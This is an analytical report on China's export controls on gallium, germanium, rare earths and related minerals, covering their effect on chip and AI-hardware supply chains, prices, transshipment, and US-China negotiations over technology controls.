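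Hard drives use magnets to spin their disks and to move the arm that reads them, so TrendForce expected the October 2025 rules to affect Seagate and Western Digital drives. Cooling systems use magnets in fans and liquid-coolant pumps. Many small fans can use ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths but are weaker, so the motors have to be larger.

Some of the electricity that data centres use comes from gas turbines whose hottest parts have yttrium-based coatings. GE Vernova, a large turbine maker, said in late 2025 that its yttrium stocks would last into 2026, according to the components distributor IBS Electronics' *GE Vernova and Washington Move to Secure Yttrium Supply*. It did not say how far into the year.

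### Can the controls reach the leading firms?

Natalucci and Rebucci claim that mineral controls cannot directly affect the firms at the core of America's technological advantage. This is true of Nvidia, Synopsys and Cadence, which sell designs, software, or chips manufactured by other companies, and buy no gallium or dysprosium for factories of their own.

Companies that build chipmaking machines are exposed to China's mineral controls. Applied Materials, a large American maker of chip equipment, told investors in its report for the quarter ending in July 2026 that China had restricted rare earths "used in certain of our products". The same filing lists limited availability of critical minerals, including through Chinese restrictions on rare earths, among the things that could disrupt its supply chain. ASML warns that limits on raw materials could affect its suppliers, its customers and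 "ASML directly", and gives China's mineral controls as an example. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, was calmer in October 2025, telling reporters "We have inventory, we have alternatives", but he acknowledged a direct impact and was less relaxed about the next three years (Sterling and Vifflin, 2025, *ASML plays down Chinese tool stockpiling, impact of rare earth restrictions*).

These statements show that companies are exposed, but not how much. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and ASML says explicitly that naming a risk does not mean it has happened. Natalucci and Rebucci counted references to export restrictions in companies' earnings calls around the world and found that by the end of 2025 Chinese mineral controls came up almost as often as American technology controls. The count shows that executives were worried, but it does not measure lost production.

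Chipmakers have been more confident. In July 2023 TSMC expected no direct effect on its production from the gallium and germanium rules (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC: Chinese Curbs on Rare Metal Exports Will Not Have Immediate Effect*). When China announced further rules in October 2025, Taiwan's economy ministry said that its chip industry did not need the newly restricted elements and got its materials mainly from Europe, the United States and Japan (Tam, 2025, *Taiwan Sees No Major Impact on Chips From China's Export Curbs*). But those new elements did not include yttrium, which had already required an export licence since April.

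Buying from Europe or Japan may not avoid dependence on China either. The United States gets some of its yttrium from Germany, Austria and South Korea, but Johnston finds that nearly all of its imported yttrium began as concentrates processed in China. A chipmaker that buys nothing from China could therefore still lose its supply of coated parts. Cory Combs, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, calls this kind of risk an indirect supply disruption. He told a congressional commission that few companies know who supplies their suppliers, so many cannot say whether a controlled compound is critical to their own products (Combs 2025, *Security Holism*).

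There is also some evidence that Chinese officials have aimed at chips. American chipmakers had trouble getting new scandium licences in early 2026, after China began asking applicants to name their end users. An anonymous US official told reporters that "it is precisely the semi industry being targeted", according to The Nation (Thailand). That is the official's interpretation, and slow licensing could have other causes.

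### Why a higher price brings little gallium

Alumina refineries dissolve bauxite in hot caustic soda, let aluminium hydroxide crystallise out, and reuse the liquid. Gallium dissolves along with the aluminium and builds up in the liquid. To sell it, a refinery has to pass some of the liquid through columns of resin that bind gallium, wash the metal off the resin, purify the resulting solution and run a current through it to deposit the metal. Another plant then refines the gallium much further for semiconductors.

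Gallium is worth so little that even a doubling of its price would not change how much alumina a refinery makes. Producing a tonne of aluminium takes roughly four tonnes of bauxite, which contain about 200 grams of gallium. At the average American import price of $580 a kilogram in 2025, that gallium would be worth $116 if the refinery recovered all of it, while the aluminium sells for thousands of dollars. In practice, refineries recover much less of the gallium.

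If gallium prices rose and stayed high, a refinery could still decide to add the extraction equipment, and one refinery might be enough to meet US demand. About 380,000 tonnes of bauxite contain as much gallium as the United States uses in a year. A refinery that recovered only a quarter of the gallium would need to process about 1.5 million tonnes of bauxite a year, which a single large plant can do. The world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, so ore supply is not an obstacle.

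Investors have more reason to worry about Chinese competition. China could produce an estimated 1.6 million kilograms of gallium a year but made about 900,000 in 2025, according to Schnebele. The unused capacity of about 700,000 kilograms is nearly 37 times American consumption. A new plant could open at today's prices and then lose its customers as soon as China relaxed its licensing and sold more.

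Germanium recovered from zinc ore works the same way. Nyrstar stopped production at its Middle Tennessee zinc mines, whose ore also supplied germanium, in November 2023 because zinc prices were falling and costs were rising, according to Tolcin. The mines stayed shut even though the average European price of germanium metal roughly tripled, from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025. Nyrstar has proposed a $150 million plant at its smelter to recover gallium and germanium. That is nearly twice the roughly $81 million that the United States spent on imported gallium metal and on germanium metal and dioxide in 2025, so it is not surprising that the company sought government support.

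Scandium has the same problem, as refiners recover it only from nickel, titanium and old waste streams. Dysprosium, terbium and yttrium differ a little because miners dig for rare earths deliberately. But miners get the elements in whatever proportions the ore contains, and refiners then have to separate them.

### Why heavy rare earths are hard to separate

No single reaction isolates one rare earth from its neighbours in the periodic table. Nearly all of them form ions with the same charge in solution, and the electrons that distinguish one element from the next sit too deep in the atom to affect its chemistry much. The main difference that can be used to separate them is the size of their ions, which shrinks by 1 or 2% from each element to the next.

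Solvent extraction uses this difference. A plant dissolves the rare earths in acid and mixes the solution with an oily liquid containing an extractant, a chemical that binds smaller ions slightly more strongly. When the liquids settle into two layers, the oil holds a little more of the heavier element and the water a little more of the lighter one. One round barely changes the mixture, so the plant repeats it in a long row of tanks, with the oil and water flowing in opposite directions.

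A simple calculation shows why the row is long. Chemists use the separation factor, written β, for the number by which one ideal stage multiplies the ratio of one element to the other. Suppose a plant wants both dysprosium and terbium at 99.9% purity. The mixture has to go from 999 parts terbium per part dysprosium at one end of the row to the reverse at the other, so the number of stages N must satisfy:

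β^N = 999 × 999, or N = ln(999²) ÷ ln β

The plant needs at least 20 stages if β is 2, and at least 35 if β is 1.5. Neighbouring heavy rare earths often have separation factors between about 1.5 and 3. Real plants need considerably more stages than the formula gives, because the formula assumes a perfect row of stages with no product withdrawn. Each row also splits the mixture at only one point, so separating seven elements takes six rows, which can add up to hundreds of tanks.

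Heavy rare earths are especially hard to separate. They make up a small part of most ores, so a plant handles a lot of liquid for each kilogram of dysprosium. They also bind tightly to the extractant, so removing them takes strong acid. A new circuit can take weeks or months to reach stable purity, and a mistake in one tank spreads to the next. Much of the skill is in running the plant, which is why export rules on know-how matter. Geopolitechs notes that China has banned exports of its rare-earth extraction and separation technology since December 2023, under a catalogue separate from the suspended October 2025 notices.

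### Substitutes, recycling and stocks

Recycling helps most with gallium and germanium, because factories that use them produce a lot of clean scrap. Recovering dysprosium from a discarded hard drive requires taking the drive apart and then separating the elements again.

| Material | Substitutes | Recycling | Known US stocks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Silicon-germanium in some radio chips; indium phosphide in some lasers | Much factory scrap; none from old products | Users hold 3,400 kg, about nine weeks' use | Schnebele |
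| Germanium | Silicon or gallium arsenide in some electronics; chalcogenide glass in infrared lenses | Factory scrap, fibre waste and old military lenses | Some held by the government; commercial stocks unknown | Tolcin |
| Yttrium | Generally none in electronics | Insignificant | Unknown | Johnston |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Light rare earths in several uses, often with worse performance | Small amounts from magnets | No government stockpile | Johnston |
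| Scandium | None where its special properties matter | None | No government stockpile | Johnston |

China's export licensing makes stockpiling harder. Its 2023 rules required a committed end use for each gallium shipment, which Schnebele says made it difficult to rebuild stocks outside China as they ran down in 2024. A trader who buys metal to store for an emergency cannot easily name its final user.

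Sources also disagree about where the United States gets its scandium. Patel says it has no working source outside China and that stocks will last months rather than years. Johnston traces 89% of American scandium oxide imports between 2021 and 2024 to Japan, which refined the oxide from Philippine material. Both could be partly right, since the import figures leave out scandium in alloys and finished parts, and a chipmaker cannot simply substitute Japanese oxide for a Chinese sputtering target.

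### How long could a factory run?

In the worst case, China would stop all exports of these materials and prevent resale through other countries. That has not happened. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, even though China's ban on direct sales to the United States was in force for most of the year.

Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, said in autumn 2025 that the company had one to two years of rare-earth supplies, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says China's rare-earth export restrictions will have limited short-term impact*. He was more concerned about how long it would take to move to suppliers in Australia and elsewhere. Later that year, a claim spread online that TSMC had only 30 days' supply. The Deep Dive's *Is TSMC's Rare Earth Supply Really About To Run Out?* (2025) traced it to a question at a Chinese government press conference, in which a reporter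 cited unnamed foreign media, and found no company filing to support it. Hou's figure is much better evidence, but he had good reason to reassure customers, and TSMC could still run short of one element or one coated part even if its overall rare-earth supply would last that long.

A leading processor factory could probably run for six months to two years before its output fell noticeably. Yttrium-coated parts would probably be the first serious problem. By February 2026, some North American coating companies had run out of yttrium oxide or were turning customers away, and stocks may be just as thin at some suppliers elsewhere. But a chip factory can afford almost any price. Yttrium oxide cost $270 a kilogram in Europe in November 2025, according to Jackson, Lampert and colleagues, which is trivial compared with the value of the chips made in a single etching chamber. Factories could also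 leave parts in place longer and accept more defective chips. If governments gave jet engines priority over chips, or if coated parts turned out to be scarcer than the oxide, even six months would be too optimistic.

Factories making gallium chips have less time. American users' own stocks would last about nine weeks, and recycled scrap and traders' supplies might stretch that to three to six months. Germanium is harder to judge because nobody publishes figures for commercial stocks, but processor factories need so little that they would probably be among the last users to run out.

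A cutoff could affect toolmakers sooner than most of their customers. Dassen said in October 2025 that ASML's supply chain held the materials it needed for "the next couple of months", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*. The alternatives he mentioned might extend that considerably, and governments would have good reason to send scarce magnets to a company that needs so few. If those efforts failed, deliveries of new machines could slip within a year, while existing factories continued to produce chips. AI companies would still receive processors, but the supply would grow more slowly than they had planned.

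## How much harm did the controls do?

China's controls shut some car factories for days or weeks in spring 2025. They have also kept gallium, germanium and several rare earths scarce and expensive outside China for much longer. There is no public record of a leading processor or memory factory stopping because it lacked a controlled mineral. The United States kept buying gallium from other countries during China's ban, and its reported use of the metal did not fall.

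### Exports before and after

Chinese gallium exports stopped when licensing began in August 2023 and restarted slowly in October. China exported 44,747 kilograms that year, less than half of the 94,399 kilograms it exported in 2022, according to Fastmarkets, which tracks commodity prices. Traders said approval generally took more than a month after they signed a contract. One Chinese exporter was still waiting for some licences after four or five months, about twice the current limit of 45 working days.

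Chinese customs recorded no direct gallium or germanium exports to the United States between the start of licensing and the formal ban of December 2024, as Fastmarkets' *China’s tighter gallium, germanium export controls* reported at the time. Licensing had therefore effectively banned direct sales to American buyers for 16 months, and some traders expected the formal ban to change little.

China's direct gallium sales to the Netherlands also ended, although Dutch buyers had previously taken most of China's raw gallium. China may have been retaliating against the Dutch government, which had joined the American controls on chipmaking machines a few months earlier. It may also have wanted to stop gallium from reaching the United States through Rotterdam, a trading hub.

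*China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025) compares average monthly exports before and after each control, using Chinese customs data up to October 2025. The table adds a rough estimate of the change in export earnings, calculated by multiplying the changes in volume and price.

| Product | Export volume | Average export price | Export earnings (rough) | Largest price rise in Europe |
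|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, raw metal | −66% | −19% | −70% | +365% |
| Germanium metal | −60% | +56% | −40% | +400% |
| Antimony oxides | −80% | +116% | −55% | +437% |
| Rare-earth magnets | +25% | −19% | No change | Not given |
| Dysprosium oxide | −29% | −12% | −40% | +289% |
| Yttrium oxide | −50% | −13% | −55% | Not given |

These averages leave out the first three to six months after each control, when trade was most disrupted. They also obscure a second drop in gallium and germanium exports in 2025. Hart and Funaiole report in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* that China's exports of raw gallium fell by 94% that year. Tolcin reports that China's germanium metal exports over the first nine months of the year were 36,656 kilograms in 2023, 18,787 in 2024 and 7,520 in 2025.

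The controls reduced exports of processed goods less than exports of raw materials. Exports of worked gallium products fell by only 4%, according to Wachtmeister, and exports of graphite, which China put under licence in late 2023, mostly returned to or near their earlier level. Graphite has more suppliers outside China, and electric-car makers needed less of it than they had expected.

### Magnets and the car factories

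The magnet controls of April 2025 did damage quickly. By May, China's magnet exports had fallen by 73%. A modern car has dozens of small electric motors, in the steering, seats, windows and pumps. Carmakers rely on frequent deliveries and keep few spare parts, so a missing magnet worth very little can stop an assembly line.

Ford closed its Explorer factory in Chicago for a week in May because it was short of magnets. Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift in Japan from late May, reportedly for the same reason. In early June CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers, said several production lines had shut. It estimated that China had approved about a quarter of the hundreds of licence applications suppliers had made since April.

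American and Chinese officials agreed at the end of June to speed up approvals. In July and August exports rose above their pre-control average, probably in part because customers were rebuilding their stocks. The worst of the shortage lasted about three months.

Foreign magnet makers recovered more slowly. China shipped no significant amount of dysprosium oxide until August 2025, and then almost all of it went to South Korea. Sales to Germany and the Netherlands had not resumed by October. At that point German magnet factories still could not buy dysprosium from China, even though German carmakers could buy finished Chinese magnets that contained it.

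### The position in late 2026

Rare-earth shipments are still "far below" their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report of 21 November carried by AsiaOne. The remark comes in a list of unmet American demands, so it almost certainly refers to exports to the United States rather than worldwide exports.

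Magnet data fit that reading. China's total magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, while those to the United States remained restricted (Hsiao, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, 2026). In August the United States received 512 tonnes, 13% less than a year earlier and 20% less than in July (MiningMX, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*, 2026).

China's exports of rare earths other than magnets fell 8.7% by weight in the first ten months of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026). Yet their value in October was 45% higher than a year before, at $82.24 million, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). Cheap elements such as cerium and lanthanum make up most of the weight, so total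 weight is a poor guide to exports of dysprosium or yttrium. The higher value could mean that China sold more of the expensive elements or that prices rose.

Yttrium matters more for chips, because it protects the inside of etching machines. China exported 934 tonnes of yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2026, 26% less than a year earlier. These customs figures come from 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%* (2026), a report by the Chinese service of Russia's Sputnik agency that cites the Japanese agency Kyodo. Japan accounts for the whole fall, as its purchases dropped from 887 tonnes to 18 after China tightened controls on exports to Japan in January. Exports to everyone else rose from about 375 tonnes to 916. American purchases roughly doubled from 2025, when hardly any yttrium arrived, but remain below their old level.

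Gallium has recovered least. China suspended its ban on sales to the United States in November 2025, but by May 2026 Hart and Funaiole could find no sign that significant exports had resumed. In May, China exported 6,000 kilograms, all to Japan, which had received none for four months (Nurmamat, 2026, *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*).

### Prices inside and outside China

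Before the controls, gallium cost about the same in China and Europe. By February 2024 it cost $500 to $550 a kilogram in Rotterdam and about $300 in China, according to Fastmarkets. Prices outside China reached a record $1,850 in April 2026, more than three times their level at the start of 2025, while Chinese prices held steady. Very pure gallium, the kind that semiconductor makers need, sold for around $2,350 in Europe in May 2026, according to SMM's *High-Purity Gallium Prices Surge in Europe* (2026).

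Traders would normally buy gallium in China and sell it in Rotterdam until the prices met, but licensing prevents this because the exporter has to name the final user before the metal leaves China. Wachtmeister adds that Western buyers were stockpiling and preferred non-Chinese supply, which would also widen the price gap.

Still, the total cost of these increases is small. The gallium the United States uses in a year would cost $35 million even at the record price. For germanium, Tolcin gives a European price of $5,380 a kilogram in October 2025, about $4,000 above the 2023 average. If American users still need the 30,000 kilograms they consumed in 2021, they would pay an extra $120 million a year. A small lens maker might struggle to pay its share of that, but high prices alone are unlikely to hold back compute.

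### How Americans kept buying

American law does not forbid buying Chinese gallium, germanium or antimony, so only the seller breaks a rule. Levi Parker, who runs the American company Gallant Metals, told Reuters that he obtained about 200 kilograms of gallium a month (BNN Bloomberg, *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China’s export ban*, 2025). Agents in China bought it from producers, and a shipping company relabelled it as iron, zinc or art supplies and sent it through another Asian country. Parker wanted 500 kilograms a month but feared that larger shipments would attract attention.

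At 2,400 kilograms a year, Parker's trade would cover about an eighth of American gallium consumption. This was one small company, so a smuggler can make a significant difference to US supply by moving only a few tonnes of metal a year.

Evidence of transshipment is clearer for antimony because the quantities are much larger. The United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years together. Neither country mines much antimony, and each has only one smelter. Both had also become top-three buyers of Chinese antimony. The Thai subsidiary of Youngsun Chemicals, a Chinese producer, shipped at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to the United States in six months, around 27 times as much as a year earlier.

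Companies also bought early. American imports of germanium metal rose from 14,000 kilograms in 2022 to 22,000 in 2023, stayed near that level in 2024, then fell to 7,000 in 2025. *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026) suggests that buyers could manage with less in 2025 because they had built up stocks. Imports of germanium dioxide rose that year, which Tolcin attributes mainly to purchases from Canada ahead of possible tariffs. Combined imports of metal and dioxide fell from 32,000 kilograms to 24,000.

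Recycling supplied much of the rest of the gallium. Most US gallium imports in 2025 came from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, where plants mainly recover it from semiconductor factory waste. Hart and Funaiole point out that most of this scrap began as Chinese metal. If new Chinese gallium stopped reaching chipmakers worldwide, there would eventually be less scrap to recycle.

### What the trade data can and cannot show

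Chinese customs data show almost no gallium exports to the United States after mid-2023, but American customs data continued to show imports from China until March 2025. The most likely explanation is that Chinese officials record a shipment's destination, while American officials record the metal's origin. Gallium shipped from China to California through South Korea could therefore appear as an export to South Korea in the Chinese data and as an import from China in the American data.

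A relabelled shipment of gallium may not be recorded as gallium. Shipping records for antimony list the cargo, the companies and the ports, but not always where the raw material came from, so they suggest that rerouting through Thailand was very likely but don't prove it for any particular load. Legitimate trade can also distort import figures, because a company that moves the same gallium between its Canadian and American plants may count it as an import more than once.

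These gaps affect the strongest claim that the controls failed. Kumar and Kotasthane argue that China cannot claim success because American gallium consumption stayed stable, and Schnebele's figures show a slight rise, from 18,700 kilograms in 2024 to 19,000 in 2025. But those figures must leave out much of the gallium that arrives in gallium arsenide wafers. Imports of these wafers fell from 424,000 kilograms in 2022 to 110,000 in 2025. Gallium makes up a little under half of gallium arsenide by weight, so even the 2025 wafers contained about 53,000 kilograms of gallium, nearly three times the reported consumption.

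China probably did not cause most of the fall in wafer imports, because it supplied only about 5% of them before the controls. Kumar and Kotasthane think that American factories made more of their own wafers from imported metal. This is plausible because metal imports rose by 14,000 kilograms in 2025, but reported consumption rose by only 300 kilograms and users' stocks did not grow. The rest may have gone to traders, refiners or government stores. Some may also have been re-exported, but there are no figures for American gallium exports. The data rule out a collapse in American gallium use, but they are too incomplete to show that no users ran short.

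### What the US Geological Survey expected

In late 2024, the US Geological Survey's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* estimated what would happen if China stopped all gallium and germanium exports for a year. China's actual ban applied only to the United States, so the estimate does not measure the ban's cost, though it is often quoted that way.

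The model first works out how scarce and expensive each metal would become outside China. It subtracts China's net exports from supply, then adds back whatever companies and governments could release from their stocks. Next it finds the price at which supply and demand balance again. For gallium, the calculation is:

s = r^0.40 − r^(−0.53)

Here r is the new price divided by the old one, and s is the lost supply as a share of what the world outside China used to consume. The two exponents are price elasticities, which measure how strongly producers and buyers respond to price. USGS estimated them from past data.

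In the model, a complete cutoff raises the gallium price to about 2.6 times its old level. Buyers then want only 60.5% of what they used before (2.6^(−0.53) ≈ 0.6), and the higher price leads producers outside China to add output equal to about 46% of the old consumption. The remaining shortage is 39.5%, and American users are assumed to lose the same share as everyone else. The germanium price rises by only 26% and the shortage is 5.5%, because other countries have more germanium stocks and spare capacity.

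The second step estimates how much output is lost because of the shortage. USGS used tables showing what each of 405 American industries buys from the others. Its model looks for the pattern of production closest to the one before the shortage that uses no more gallium or germanium than is available. Most of the semiconductor industry's products contain neither metal, so the model limits the direct loss to the part of each industry that uses gallium or germanium. It also subtracts the higher cost of the metal from the profits of the companies that buy it.

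A complete gallium cutoff would reduce US output by $3.1 billion, or 0.013% (range $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion). A germanium cutoff would reduce it by $0.4 billion, and losing both would reduce it by $3.4 billion (range $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion). Nearly all of the loss would come from products that companies could not make, with higher prices accounting for only about 6% of the gallium loss and 2% of the germanium loss.

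Makers of semiconductors and related devices would bear about $1.4 billion of the gallium loss, or 46.5%. That industry makes light-emitting diodes and solar cells as well as chips. The rest would be spread thinly across circuit-board assembly, car electronics, computers and many other industries. Relative to their size, makers of photographic equipment, toys and light bulbs would lose the most from a gallium cutoff, while makers of optical instruments and lenses would lose the most from a germanium cutoff.

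The model's largest omission is foreign-made goods. If a Taiwanese factory ran out of gallium and could not supply radio chips to an American phone company, the model would not include the loss. It also treats all forms of each metal as interchangeable, although a company that needs very pure crystals cannot use crude metal. It assumes that customers cannot switch between products, for example from fibre-optic cable to a wireless link, although switching would reduce the damage. The model measures output in dollars, so a delayed radar counts the same as a delayed toy of equal value.

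Events have not followed the model closely. European germanium prices rose by as much as 400% when China's exports fell by 60%, whereas the model predicted a 26% rise from a complete cutoff. In the model, stocks could cover a loss of up to 58% of China's exports. It seems that the owners of those stocks held on to them, or that other buyers were building up their own. The extra gallium production in the model has not appeared either. Schnebele estimates that primary output outside China was about 9,000 kilograms in both 2024 and 2025. I would treat $3.4 billion as a reasonable order of magnitude for the cost of a total cutoff, but not as a measure of what China's controls have cost.

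### Chips, cars and weapons

Combs distinguishes three ways mineral controls can hurt the United States: American factories may lose access to a material, foreign suppliers may lose access to it, or everyone may pay more. Carmakers suffered the first two in 2025. Chipmakers have mainly faced higher prices and trouble getting licences, and few of the documented problems involve AI processors.

Gallium arsenide is the best-documented case in semiconductors. AXT, an American company that makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, said in its results for the last quarter of 2025 that China had not approved any exports of the wafers to the United States, though the company had generally received permits for Asia and Europe. Neo Performance Materials, the main North American gallium supplier, said that a shortage of scrap was limiting its growth. These problems affect makers of radio chips and data-centre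 lasers rather than AI processors.

The controls on yttrium and scandium come closer to affecting the main chip supply. Some North American coating companies ran out of yttrium oxide, and American chipmakers had difficulty getting scandium licences in early 2026. Japan's shortage could have wider effects because Japanese companies make much of the world's chipmaking equipment. One large Japanese maker of electronic components told Kyodo in November that it was relying on its stocks. The government's chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, denied that Japan was about to run out of yttrium.

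The controls have not measurably reduced the supply of compute. Small effects could easily go unnoticed, because companies rarely say why a machine arrived late or a part cost more. But a shortage serious enough to cut the output of AI chips would be hard to hide from customers already competing for the chips.

Military suppliers have had more trouble, and they have less chance of relief because China still bans exports for American military use. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that a company making drone parts for the US military had delayed orders by up to two months while it looked for magnets from outside China. Hart and Funaiole cite an estimate that one battery of THAAD, an American missile-defence system, needs about 77 kilograms of gallium. That would cost roughly $140,000 at the record price, for a system worth over a billion dollars, so the manufacturer's difficulty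 would be finding the gallium, not paying for it.

### What the controls cost China

Chinese gallium producers lost little money. At about $300 a kilogram, all the gallium China exported in 2022 would have been worth $28 million. Losing 70% of those sales would cost the producers about $20 million a year, split among several companies. USGS puts China's net gallium exports in 2022 at only a quarter of world output, so the producers still had a large market at home.

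Some Chinese gallium appears to be going unsold. Producers' stocks rose by 65% in April 2026 alone, according to Asian Metal's *Monthly Gallium Market Report Apr 2026* (2026), although their output was also slightly higher than a year earlier. Germanium and antimony exporters recovered some of their losses by charging more for what they could still sell.

Magnet makers had much more to lose. China exported $3.4 billion of rare earths and magnets in 2024, or about $280 million a month. A 73% fall, like the one in magnet exports in May 2025, would cost exporters about $200 million in sales in a month. Much of that business returned over the summer, and Chinese magnet exporters have since had record sales. So far, Combs seems right that mineral controls hurt China much less than tariffs do.

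China also had to police its own exporters. In May 2025 the commerce ministry said that foreign organisations had "colluded with domestic lawbreakers" to evade the controls, and the government began a campaign against smuggling that month. Offenders risk fines, a ban on future exports and, in serious cases, more than five years in prison. A lawyer at White & Case told Reuters that Chinese companies can face prosecution even for sales that take place abroad, or for failing to check who would end up using the metal.

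The price gap makes this effort harder. At April 2026 prices, a smuggler could buy a kilogram of gallium in China and sell it abroad for over $1,000 more. Parker's 200 kilograms a month would fill about 34 litres, less than a large suitcase, and customs officers would have to find it among ordinary shipments of zinc and art supplies.

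## What has China gained from the controls?

China has used its mineral controls to reverse or delay some new American restrictions, but the main US limits on advanced chips and chipmaking machines remain. Its clearest gain came in November 2025, when the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China paused its October package. China also gained access to better Nvidia chips, though money, lobbying and fear of Huawei explain those sales at least as well as minerals do. In November 2026 the United States tightened its chip controls again, and China does not appear to have retaliated so far. The two governments reached several understandings on AI in 2026, but none limits compute.

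### December 2024: a ban that won nothing at first

On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, published two rules on advanced computing and chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 organisations to its Entity List, a register of foreign buyers that need a licence for American goods, according to the legal summary *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). The main rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), extended American jurisdiction to more chipmaking equipment made in other countries.

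MOFCOM banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day. Given the timing, China was almost certainly retaliating. Companies and governments had expected the American rules for months, so MOFCOM had probably prepared its notice in advance.

China won no visible concession with the ban. Washington kept the new rules, and the Biden administration had only seven weeks left in office and little reason to undo its own policy. The ban changed little for gallium and germanium, because licensing had already stopped direct sales. But when the two governments negotiated a truce in the autumn of 2025, China could offer to suspend the ban, which was less than a year old.

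### Spring 2025: magnets for design software

The next round began on 2 April 2025, when President Trump announced steep new tariffs. Two days later China answered with tariffs of its own and the licensing rule for seven rare earths. By 9 April the new American tariff on Chinese goods had reached 125%. Negotiators met in Geneva in May and cut most of these tariffs for 90 days.

In Geneva, China also promised to lift the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. American officials believed this covered rare-earth licences. But MOFCOM had written the licensing rule to apply to every country, so it could argue that the rule was not a countermeasure against the United States.

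Soon after the agreement, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US law. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* attributes China's withholding of rare-earth licences to this warning. Trump's officials accused China of breaking its promise and looked for something to withhold in return.

Over six days, BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and the German company Siemens that they now needed licences to sell chip-design software to China. It also restricted jet-engine parts, nuclear materials and ethane, a component of natural gas, and loaded ethane tankers sat idle at American ports. The letters to companies cited the risk of military use, but TTNews' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* reports that the real purpose was to make China approve rare-earth licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, more or less confirmed this on television when he said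 that the United States was "strong enough to annoy you back equally".

The two sides met again in London in June. Trump then announced that China would supply magnets and "any necessary rare earths", and the Commerce Department withdrew the software restrictions by early July.

The cause of this episode is clearer than most in the dispute because the officials involved described the exchange in public. China's gain is less obvious. It regained access to design software by approving export licences, but it had lost that access only because it was withholding them, so its access at the end of the summer was the same as at the start of the spring.

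China did gain a precedent for negotiating over US export controls. The United States had usually defended these controls as security measures and kept them out of trade talks, while China had long wanted them included. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that the US government had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls". He expected China and others to keep pushing on the issue.

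The talks also seem to have slowed new American measures. By June BIS had drafted a rule on the subsidiaries of listed companies, and officials were considering sanctions on large Chinese technology firms. TTNews reports that officials were already debating how to time these steps to avoid disrupting the negotiations. China gains from every month of delay, but outsiders can rarely measure the delays because officials seldom announce them.

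### Did magnets pay for the H20?

Nvidia designed the H20 in late 2023 to comply with the American limits on sales to China. The chip does far fewer calculations a second than Nvidia's best products but has plenty of fast memory, so it is poorly suited to training large models but well suited to inference, which means running a trained model. On 9 April 2025, the same day the tariff reached 125%, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The government reversed course in July, and Nvidia announced on the 14th that it expected to receive licences.

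PC Gamer's *The US squeezed Nvidia's AI chip export deal with China into negotiations* quotes Lutnick's explanation to Reuters: "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." If he was right, China's rare-earth controls had secured access to an AI chip, a much larger gain than the return of some software.

There are good reasons to doubt him. An official who has just lifted a security restriction has an obvious reason to call it part of a good trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the talks with China, had told the Senate just after the London meeting that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". TTNews reported in June that the core ban on high-end AI chips was not up for negotiation in London. Rhodium Group points out that officials first claimed in July that they had always meant the H20 ban as a bargaining chip.

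Nvidia's lobbying is another possible explanation. Huang met Trump on 10 July, four days before the company's announcement. Huang argued that the US chip controls were handing the Chinese market to Huawei, and Lutnick adopted a version of this argument, saying he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack". In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. That condition would be strange if the US had already allowed the sales in exchange for Chinese magnet exports.

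China's treatment of the H20 also suggests that it had not bargained hard for the chip. Its 2024 energy-efficiency rules technically barred H20 installations, as Rhodium Group notes, and in August 2025 officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. The US need for magnets probably made the reversal easier for Washington to accept. But neither government published the full terms agreed in London, and the public evidence does not show that China asked for the H20 in return for licences.

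### Autumn 2025: the Affiliates Rule

BIS issued its rule on subsidiaries, the Affiliates Rule, on 29 September 2025. Until then, restrictions on a company on the Entity List did not automatically apply to its legally separate subsidiaries, so the company could set up a new subsidiary and keep buying American goods through it unless BIS listed that one too.

The Affiliates Rule closed this loophole with a 50% ownership test that counts indirect ownership and adds together the holdings of different listed companies. Suppose one listed company owns 30% of a chip distributor and another owns 25%. Together they own 55%, so an American supplier would need a licence to sell to the distributor. The supplier would also have to find out who owned the distributor, which can be difficult when the owners are private Chinese companies.

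MOFCOM published its six October notices ten days later. On 10 October Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods and new controls on critical software. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, fell by 2.7% that day. Negotiators agreed the outline of a truce in Kuala Lumpur later that month, and Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, approved it in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended the October notices for the same period.

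The Wire China writes that China's rare-earth restrictions "forced" Washington to delay expanding its controls. The word seems fair, because each side put a one-year pause on a rule that was only weeks old, and the two governments announced the pauses as parts of the same deal. No other American concession on technology matches a Chinese mineral measure so closely.

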